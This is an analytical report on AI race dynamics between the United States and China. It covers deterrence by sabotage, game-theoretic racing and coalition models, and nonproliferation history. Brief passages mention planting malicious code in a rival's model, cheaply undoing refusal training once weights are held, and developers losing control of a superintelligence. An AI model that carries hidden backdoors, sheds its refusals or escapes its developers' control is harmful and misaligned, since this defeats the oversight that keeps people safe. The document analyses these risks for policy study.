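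Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China will expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

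Delaney puts the chance of the first at about 70% and of the other two at about 60% each, given the ones before, which multiply to roughly 25%. The estimate is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39% if each figure is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower.

For the standoff to hold, rivals must be able to see how far a project has advanced, recognise when it becomes intolerable, damage it badly enough to matter, and do so without starting a nuclear war.

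**Visibility.** Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because its spies are capable and American companies' security is unlikely to keep them out. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so its government could have good information and still misjudge what was coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. This balance is hard to achieve because a spy who can watch a project may also be able to steal from it.

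Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI development has no obvious line comparable to a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat. A leading state could add data centres and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague lines can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

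**Workable sabotage.** *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Delaney is more optimistic because the chips are concentrated in a few large sites. An attacker could also plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, making the leader reluctant to trust it with military work. But the leader could move its chips underground or spread the training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular data centre. They expect sabotage to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

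If so, the rival has to keep succeeding. Suppose it needs three years to catch up, each successful attack gains it six months, and each attack has an 80% chance of working. It then needs six successes, and the chance that six attacks in a row work is 26%.

**Controlled escalation.** China's possible attacks on US AI development range from hacking a training run to cutting cables, killing researchers and firing missiles at data centres. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high above the United States could wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China would begin with mild attacks, which would leave time to negotiate. The United States might think China was bluffing, since China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them. Harsher attacks would hit the territory of the United States, which has nuclear weapons and might well retaliate.

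Whether the leader backs down depends on what each side has at stake. With the earlier numbers, a rival whose survival was at stake should accept up to a 50% risk of war to stop the project, while a leader that valued dominance a tenth as highly should accept only about 9%. But the rival's survival is at stake only if it expects its nuclear deterrent to fail. Otherwise, it may have no more at stake than the leader, and so no advantage in resolve. The threat of serious sabotage is therefore most credible when nuclear deterrence is about to fail, and much less credible when the leader is slowly gaining subnuclear dominance. Cyberattacks may happen in either case, because states already carry them out in peacetime.

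### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the belief that the United States must build superintelligence first because the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If that belief were right, superintelligence would have to improve military power very quickly, because otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents.

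A rival that understood this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid that danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide the project, but the enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they still expected to win, but that would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying does not solve the problem either, because rivals that can steal the technology may keep up, and those that cannot have more reason to use force.

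The assumptions behind the race also make winning it more dangerous. An AI able to overpower the world's militaries would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and very rapid progress would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

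Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. The table uses their numbers, arranged to fit that description. Each cell lists the state's payoff first, then the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
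| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. The state expects 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even a rather unreliable system for checking compliance would be good enough.

But the result depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than winning alone. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, the state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will show restraint. If winning alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint 10, the state should race no matter what its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly how advocates of racing see it.

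Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that reflect the view of those who advocate racing: 3 to each side for mutual restraint, 4 to a state that races alone, 0 to the state it leaves behind, and 2 each if both race. They cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain complete dominance. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state that races still does no worse if its rival holds back (3 either way) and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0). The case for restraint therefore depends on cooperation bringing additional benefits, as they argue it would.

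An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much harder restraint could become near the end of a race to superintelligence. In the example, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build one, compared with the 11% confidence required in the table.

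### The suicide region

Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything, but is much more pessimistic about whether danger will make states hold back. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI. It costs I and has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, the two states divide a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share s. If it is unsafe, each of them suffers damage D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

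Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys first if leading pays more than following. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, leaving

V > I / ((1 − 2s)π)

Suppose that I is 1, D is 1,000, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. A state with no rival would need a prize of at least 112 to justify deploying the AI, but a state with a rival will deploy it for any prize above 1.1. Between those values, states deploy even though they expect to lose, which is why Tan calls the range a suicide region. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe raises the top of the range to 223 but doesn't change the bottom.

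Concern about safety can intensify a race to deploy AI. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, and that an unsafe AI would do it 1,000 units of damage. Deploying first cuts its expected damage from 200 to 100, so it would do so even if winning the race brought no other benefit.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits is safe as long as it can retaliate, and an attacker bears the damage if its strike fails. According to Tan, the AI race has no equivalent of a second strike because the winner will dominate the loser completely. In the model, this corresponds to a follower's share of about zero. The table shows what happens if the follower keeps more.

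| Follower's share of the prize | Prize at which a state deploys to avoid being second | Prize at which deploying is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 112 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 150 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 187 |
| 49% | 56 | 220 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough | 224 |

The suicide region disappears only when the follower keeps nearly half the prize. Nuclear weapons alone would hardly guarantee the follower that share, because they protect territory much better than wealth.

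A nuclear deterrent would matter more through the damage it threatens to the leader. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. Tan's penalty is money that a regulator would confiscate for deploying an AI without a safety certificate, but nuclear retaliation would have a similar effect. Suppose that using a safe AI to dominate the follower carries a 5% chance of retaliation that would reduce the leader's payoff by 1,000. If the follower's share is zero, this risk raises the prize needed to justify deployment from 1.1 to 51.

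The leader could avoid that by deploying its AI without trying to disarm or conquer anyone. It would gain less, perhaps dominance below the nuclear level, and would still have reason to hurry. The follower would no longer have to race to survive, so the model would make it much less desperate. But both states could still race for wealth and conventional power, and a nuclear deterrent would not protect either of them from an AI that nobody controlled.

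The model also leaves out the possibility that both states hold back, because its players choose only between deploying first and coming second. Tan mentions an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The disagreement may be partly about timing. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would have time to be careful. Near the finish, though, the same information might lead the losing state to rush out an unsafe AI. Agreements to hold back are therefore probably easiest to reach while neither side is close to deploying.

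### Reassuring a frightened rival

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that it will not use its power against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They call it "trampling" when a country uses an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Fear of being trampled could lead a rival to start a preventive war even if the United States could never trample it.

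Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then destroy the rival. The overall risk is 10%. If the rival values its survival at 1,000, its expected loss from waiting is 100, so it would prefer a preventive attack that was sure to work and in which it would lose 80. If American reassurance cut the 40% to 20%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 50 and the rival would wait.

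Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. One is the commitment problem. The other is that American intentions could change, because a new government takes office or because power changes the people who hold it.

Spending money to show goodwill proves little. A state that secretly planned to coerce its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the money just as readily. Public promises have some value, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state need not care much about foreign opinion.

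A deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked looks more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone. It would be hard to make the deposit large enough, since a deposit worth 5% of the economy today would be worth only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger. The United States might also be powerful enough to take its chips back.

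Another approach is to make trampling impossible. Developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or weapons could have controls that let them fire only in response to an attack. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply undo the training. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret models, and that models trained to refuse would not help build successors without that training.

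Patell and Guest also propose more ordinary steps, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They think a combination of measures might satisfy a rival that was unsure of American capabilities and intentions, but not one that was certain it would be trampled. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, without considering whether a leader could build that trust.

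These proposals seem most useful as a supplement to a working nuclear deterrent. A rival whose submarines are safe can give the United States the benefit of the doubt, because it can still retaliate if it turns out to be wrong. If it expects to lose its submarines, it needs much stronger guarantees, and nobody yet knows how to provide them.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies well-developed ideas about deterrence and shows which policies would not carry over. The commitment problem does carry over, because it does not depend on where a rival's power comes from. Advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, also depends on a scarce physical input, and several of the works compare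 controlling advanced chips to controlling enriched uranium and plutonium.

The nuclear analogy is weaker on who builds the technology, since governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start but private companies lead in AI. A rival might mistake a company's commercial project for a government's bid for dominance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

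An AI monopoly is hard to keep because rivals can steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be run in as many copies as the thief's chips allow. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only level five would stop a determined and well-funded state. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model, so theft would close the gap in quality but not in quantity. Copying also makes agreements harder to enforce, because controls on chips do much less once a powerful model has leaked.

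AI capability increases by degrees, whereas a country either has a working nuclear bomb or does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. In this model, a state's advantage depends on the size of its lead, not on whether it reaches a particular level first.

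The gap in capability depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the lead. A six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. People who expect AI to speed up AI research therefore think that a lead of a few months could be decisive, while those who expect steady progress do not. Even a state with far more capable AI has to turn that advantage into weapons before it can defeat an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that this is unlikely to happen quickly.

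In 1945 the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government what nuclear weapons could do. Hatz reports that many scholars see no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. Two governments could disagree about whether the same data centre threatened anyone's survival. A rival that waited for proof might be too late to counter the lead, but acting early might start a war over a lead that would have faded anyway.

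## Models of when powerful states combine

A state that cannot match a leading state alone can look for partners. Researchers use formal models of coalitions to predict which states will act together, which they will leave out, and whether the members will turn on one another after they win.

### The smallest winning coalition

The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that a coalition should be just large enough to win, which he called the size principle. Suppose three of five equal states can defeat the other two and take a prize of 120, or 40 each. A fourth member would cut each share to 30 without making victory more certain, so the three should exclude it.

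Damiani (2026) explains in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* that the principle assumes players are rational, know everything relevant, can pay one another to join, and are in a zero-sum contest, where one side gains only what the other loses. A coalition of everybody is then worthless because nobody is left to take from. Riker's evidence came largely from the history of political parties. After the War of 1812, nearly every American politician belonged to one party, which broke into factions. Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, rebuilt a smaller majority, partly by driving members out.

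Poor information makes coalitions larger. In one of Riker's examples, two blocs of 48 players compete for five independents, and a bloc needs three of them to reach the 51 required to win. A bloc that cannot tell who will accept should make offers to four or five. Nobody knows how much power a given lead in AI confers, so by this reasoning states that combine against an AI leader should want more partners than they seem to need.

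Damiani finds Riker's proof loose and mostly verbal. The point about information also makes the principle hard to refute, because Riker's defenders can blame any oversized coalition on uncertainty. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed the manuscript for the publisher, objected to its heavy reliance on zero-sum contests. The objection matters for nuclear states because a war could leave all of them worse off.

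Data on real alliances provide some statistical support. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* describes a 2016 study by Benjamin Fordham and Paul Poast, who found that states are most likely to form an alliance when the members together hold about 30% of the world's capabilities. In 2012 their index, which combines military, economic and demographic measures, gave the United States about 14% and China about 22%, so an alliance of the two would have been slightly larger than the most likely size. The study found only that overwhelmingly large coalitions are less likely, so the review goes too far in concluding that they cannot exist. A 30% share is also well short of a majority, so it is enough to win only if many other states stay out of the fight.

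### Which states survive a balance of power

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, ask whether states can survive with nobody to protect them but each other. In their model, states hold shares of the world's resources, and any group with more than half can defeat the rest. The system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. A stricter kind, resource stability, requires that shares change only because some economies grow faster than others. They conclude that both kinds are possible.

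A state survives in this model if it is essential, meaning that some losing group would win if the state joined it. Suppose four states have powers of 1, 4, 4 and 4. Any two of the larger states can win, with 8 of the 13 units of power, and the smallest state never changes the result. No state loses a useful ally if the smallest disappears, so the others can divide it among themselves.

When four states have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, every state is essential. The strongest can win with any one partner, and the other three can win together because they hold 12 of the 22 units of power.

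An essential state can also protect itself by giving up resources. If the states with 5 and 10 units plan to divide up the state with 3, the threatened state can give one unit, a third of its resources, to the strongest, which then holds exactly half of the total, or 11 of 22. The others cannot defeat the strongest state now, but it still needs a partner to win. No state should agree to be that partner, because a state with more than half could destroy its helper next, so the threatened state keeps its independence.

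Small, inessential states might do better under collective security, in which every member promises to defend any other, but such promises are hard to make believable. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models when collective security and the balance of power can protect every state without an outside authority to enforce agreements.

### Coalitions that do not turn on themselves

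Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a harsher model in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). It describes politicians in dictatorships, who may help purge others and later be purged themselves. States are in a similar position because no higher authority can hold them to an agreement.

In the model, any group with a majority of the power can eliminate everyone else. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both has a majority of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. Such a group could expel the other members and would probably hold together afterwards.

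If three states have powers of 3, 4 and 5, Riker's principle implies that the two weakest would combine against the strongest, because their 7 units are the smallest possible majority of 12. But the state with 4 could then eliminate the state with 3. The weakest state can foresee this, so it refuses to combine. The weaker member of any other pair would face the same danger, so all three stay together.

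The example now includes a fourth state with a power of 10. In any pair, the stronger member would end up eliminating the weaker one. The table shows the larger groups.

| Members | Combined power | Share held by the strongest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 42% | Holds together |
| 3, 4, 10 | 17 | 59% | The strongest takes over |
| 3, 5, 10 | 18 | 56% | The strongest takes over |
| 4, 5, 10 | 19 | 53% | The strongest takes over |
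| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 22 | 45% | The other three eliminate the strongest |

The three weaker states combine against the strongest because it would end up controlling any group it joined, while none of the three can dominate the other two.

The strongest state needs to persuade only one of its three opponents to stay neutral, since the other two would have at most 9 units against its 10. But because of the commitment problem, it cannot credibly promise to spare a state that stays neutral, so its opponents stay united.

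In Niou and colleagues' model, the strongest state in this example can survive by giving away resources. It could give 6 units to the state with 5, which would then have 11 and no further need to join an attack, but this would leave the strongest state with only 4. Its survival therefore depends on being able to transfer its power to another state. A state can cede territory or money, but skill at building AI may be harder to transfer.

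The model does not always favour the weak. With powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10, a coalition of the three weakest would fail because the state with 8 would dominate it. The two strongest cannot form a pair either, since the state with 10 would eliminate its partner. They can, however, combine with the state that has 3. No member of this group has a majority of its 21 units, and no pair could expel the third and then stay together. The model predicts this group because its members get a larger share of the spoils than they would with the state that has 4. Two great powers can thus combine against a middling one if they include a small state, whose presence stops the stronger from eliminating the other.

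These results assume that a majority always wins, that fighting costs nothing and that victory leaves each winner's power unchanged. Without the last assumption, the alliance of 3, 4 and 5 may not hold. If the state with 5 seized more than 6 of the defeated state's 10 units, it would hold over half of the total and could eliminate its allies. To prevent this, the three states would need to agree on how to divide the units, and be able to enforce the agreement, before they attacked.

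### A leader that grows too fast

If the strongest state's power rises from 10 to 13, it holds 52% of the total and can eliminate all three opponents at once, so their coalition would form too late to stop it. The turning point is 12, where its power equals their combined power.

The faster the leader grows, the less time the weaker states have to notice the danger, settle their own quarrels and assemble their forces. If the leader grows 2% a month while the others stand still, it takes just over nine months to get from 10 to 12. At 10% a month, it takes less than two months.

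*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this kind of turning point "escape velocity". It argues that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed after their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union became allies once the threat was serious enough. On this view, a transition to superintelligence over a few years could leave the United States dominant, while one lasting decades would give China and smaller powers time to combine.

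The historical comparison is useful but imperfect, because those conquerors made the danger obvious by invading their neighbours, whereas a state gaining power inside its data centres gives much less warning. A reader of the essay comments that copies of one AI may cooperate better than rival organisations can, which could let the leader keep growing past the size at which organisations usually become unwieldy.

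### Adding a second strike

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a majority can always eliminate others, but this is not always possible when states have nuclear weapons. The following extension of the model illustrates this but is not one of Acemoglu and colleagues' results.

In the earlier example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, suppose the two strongest states each have a secure second strike. The state with 10 would gain 5 by eliminating the state with 5, but would lose 100 if that state retaliated. By the earlier first-strike inequality, ignoring the resources needed to mount the attack, the strongest state should attack only if it is more than about 95% sure of destroying all of the other state's weapons.

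The states with 5 and 10 units of power can now form a coalition, although the stronger one holds two-thirds of the coalition's power. Neither has to trust the other's intentions. Together they hold 15 of the 22 units, enough to eliminate the two unarmed states.

This reverses the result without nuclear weapons, where the state with power 5 needed the states with 3 and 4 for protection and the strongest state was the victim. Once the two strongest states have second-strike capability, they are safe from each other and the non-nuclear states are exposed. Even if the strongest state's power rises to 13, it no longer threatens the state with 5, though it still threatens the other two.

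Armed states will not necessarily attack an exposed one. They may gain more from trade than from conquest, or may not care enough to fight. But an unarmed state's obvious remedy is to build its own second-strike capability. If the members want to keep their power over it, they have to stop it before it finishes, so it has strong reasons to build quickly and in secret.

The arrangement also lasts only as long as second-strike capabilities do. If better sensors made the strongest state 99% confident that a disarming attack would succeed, the state with 5 would be in danger again and need its old allies. It might therefore prefer to keep the weaker states independent as insurance, even while helping to deny them nuclear weapons. Its partner could also still gain subnuclear dominance over it.

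### When cooperation lasts

States that are safe from each other may still cheat on agreements with each other. Suppose two states agree not to sell advanced chips to outsiders. Each would like to sell chips secretly while the other keeps the agreement. Companies in a cartel face the same temptation when they agree to keep prices high.

Let T be a state's payoff in one period from defecting while its partner cooperates, C each state's payoff when both cooperate, and P each state's payoff when both punish each other after cooperation breaks down, with T > C > P. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's.

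Assume that each state cooperates until it sees the other defect and then never cooperates again. Cooperation is worth C in every period, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Defection is worth T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. At that weight, cooperating and defecting are both worth 12. A state that gives the next period a weight of 0.6 gets 15 from cooperating and 13 from defecting, so it keeps the agreement.

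| Situation | T | C | P | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Cheating is more tempting | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Punishment is milder | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.80 |

Slow detection makes cooperation harder because a cheater collects T for longer. If cheating takes two periods to discover, δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. If it takes four, δ must be at least 0.84.

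The weight a state puts on the future, δ, also depends on how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A state might value next year's payoff at 95% of this year's but see only a 50% chance that the agreement will still exist by then. Its δ is then 0.475, just too low to sustain the agreement under the original payoffs. Rapid AI progress could lower δ in this way if governments expected one side to pull ahead soon.

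The condition fails if defection makes the defector too strong to punish. Suppose that secretly building superintelligence would give a state a payoff of 10 now and 8 in every later period, whatever its partner did. The formula then gives a threshold of 2, which no state can meet. The promise of future cooperation cannot deter a state that would no longer need it, so deterrence has to come from something else, such as a second strike that still works or inspections that catch the project early.

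Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to nuclear proliferation, notably in Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of collusion between nuclear powers.

### What a coalition against outsiders needs

Together, the models suggest five conditions for a lasting coalition that keeps others from acquiring a capability.

1. The members share a gain from exclusion. Each must be worse off if an outsider gets the capability, for example because it loses bargaining power. A member that would welcome the newcomer as an ally against another member has no such interest.

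2. They can divide the benefits so that each does better by taking part. This requires something divisible, such as money, markets or access to chips. Status as the world's leading power is hard to split.

3. They can see cheating soon enough to respond. The cartel condition shows how quickly delay raises the threshold. Members also have to notice an outsider's progress while they can still stop it.

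4. They can afford enforcement. Suppose an entrant would cost the members 100 and enforcement would cut the chance of entry from 50% to 20%. They should spend no more than 30 on it, including the expected cost of any war that enforcement might start.

5. The members are safe from each other. They may have balanced powers, like the states with 3, 4 and 5, or second strikes that make elimination too costly.

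Coalition members can struggle to agree on a lasting division of the benefits. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) imagines three countries dividing a surplus of 300 by majority vote. They start with 100 each, but two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a still better deal, and the cycle can continue without end. Nordhaus calls this the stab-in-the-back syndrome. Fixing the division in advance by a simple rule avoids it, but a rigid rule may not suit members whose power is changing quickly.

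Some of the conditions also conflict. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating might reveal where a member keeps its mobile missiles, making that member more vulnerable to its partners. A larger coalition can cut off more of an outsider's suppliers, but it has to share the benefits more widely and watch more members.

### Will outsiders combine in return?

Many scholars of international relations would expect such a coalition to provoke another. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance against a dominant power by building up their own strength or forming alliances. The political scientist Quincy Wright had earlier written, in a passage that Niou and colleagues quote, that any aggressor should expect to meet "an invincible combination of the others".

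In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt revised the theory, arguing that states balance against threats, not against power alone. A state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive aims. This helps explain why many countries allied with the United States during the Cold War rather than against it, even though it was the richer superpower.

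Both theories predict trouble for a coalition that openly keeps others weak. But outsiders can balance effectively only if they have enough power. In the example with second strikes, the two outsiders together have 7 units of power against the coalition's 15, so an alliance between them would be hopeless. They would have to build up their own strength, which the coalition is trying to prevent, or persuade one of its members to change sides.

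Outsiders could more easily persuade a coalition member to leave if nuclear weapons did not exist. Suppose the state with 10 had formed a pair with the state with 3. The outsiders, with 4 and 5, could point out to the weaker partner that the strongest state would eventually eliminate it, and that the three weaker states could win together. A partner with a secure second strike has much less to fear and can stay in the coalition. Nuclear deterrence may therefore give the states that could make balancing work less reason to balance.

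Walt's version also suggests that outsiders might see less reason to oppose a coalition that shared the benefits of AI widely and left other countries' territory and governments alone. Weak states without strong allies might even side with it, which theorists call bandwagoning. But the members would have to give up some of the gains from excluding others, and outsiders would have to believe that this restraint would last.

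### Free riders and penalties

A coalition may fail even if nobody opposes it, because its members leave the work to each other. Suppose five states benefit equally from keeping an entrant out, and each contribution to enforcement costs the contributor 10 and brings every state 4. Each contribution produces a total benefit of 20, so all five states gain if everyone contributes. But a state that contributes spends 10 and gets back only 4, so it prefers to leave enforcement to the others. If one state received 12 of the 20, it would contribute whatever the others did. Coalitions of a few large states with much at stake should therefore suffer less from free riding than large coalitions of small states.

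Nordhaus studied the same problem in climate policy, where every country benefits from other countries' emission cuts. In a simple version of his model with ten identical countries and no penalties, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. As a coalition grows, each member has to make larger cuts, so leaving becomes more attractive.

Threatening to dissolve the whole agreement if anyone cheats, as in the cartel example, does little to prevent cheating in a large group, because carrying out the threat would hurt every member that had kept the agreement, often over a small violation. The threat is more believable between two great powers, since either one's defection could ruin the agreement anyway.

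Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone outside. The tariff hurts outsiders but, at low rates, benefits the countries that impose it, so members have a reason to carry out the punishment. Ordinary sanctions often lack this advantage. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe.

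In one calculation, all the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Without a tariff on nonmembers, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would escape the members' tariffs and could impose its own on countries still outside.

Nordhaus then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, about 5% was enough. At $100, not every region joined even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions cost so much that many preferred to pay the tariff.

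This is good evidence that modest penalties can overcome free riding in principle, but the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Retaliation would matter more against a small club, which buys less from outsiders and so can hurt them less. The model also covers only one period, a limitation of early climate-club models that *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) sets out to address. In a race for AI, what states lose by joining or staying out could change every few months.

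A coalition against newcomers also has a different aim from a climate club, which penalises outsiders so that they will join. The coalition wants some outsiders to stay out. It would need penalties mainly for third countries that might supply an entrant with chips, materials or expertise. A tariff could work on those countries, since they have only sales to lose by cooperating. It would probably not stop the entrant itself if its government thought its survival depended on getting the capability. Like the regions facing a carbon price of $100, the entrant would accept the penalty, and the coalition would have to raise the penalty much further or let the entrant in.

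## How nuclear powers have acted against newcomers

The nuclear powers have faced this choice since 1945. Nonproliferation, the effort to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons, is the main historical test of collective dominance, because no single power could police the world and the two strongest were enemies for much of the period.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although dozens have the money and skills to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. This comparison may overstate what the nuclear powers achieved, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time and many of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted the bomb. We have to judge the nuclear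 powers' record by looking at what they did and to which countries.

### Two early failures

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and controls set up later. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan never took effect.

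The Baruch Plan faced the commitment problem on both sides. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and it expected Western countries to outvote it in the new authority. The United States would not give up its monopoly in return for a promise. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build a bomb, so he might have refused any plan.

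By 1963 the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and the newcomer was China. That July President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban, and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and would not discuss it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but agreed to sound out the Soviet government again. The Soviet ambassador replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted, and China tested one on 16 October.

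Khrushchev had quarrelled bitterly with Mao, but he still claimed to lead the communist world, and joining the United States in an attack on a communist country would have ruined that claim. On the American side, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. American intelligence also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plants that worried Washington most might have missed the one that made the bomb's fuel.

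When the Soviet Union raised the same idea of acting against the Chinese bomb during the 1969 border crisis, the United States was unwilling. Both superpowers disliked the bomb, but they never wanted to act at the same time.

### The treaty and the suppliers' group

The superpowers found it easier to agree on rules for other states. They began drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1960s, and it came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These states promise not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise not to seek it and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

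In return, the non-nuclear members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Gibbons (2021) describes the disarmament clause as a "watered down" answer to demands for a real commitment. The clause has no deadline. The treaty also has no penalties for cheating, and a member can leave with three months' notice.

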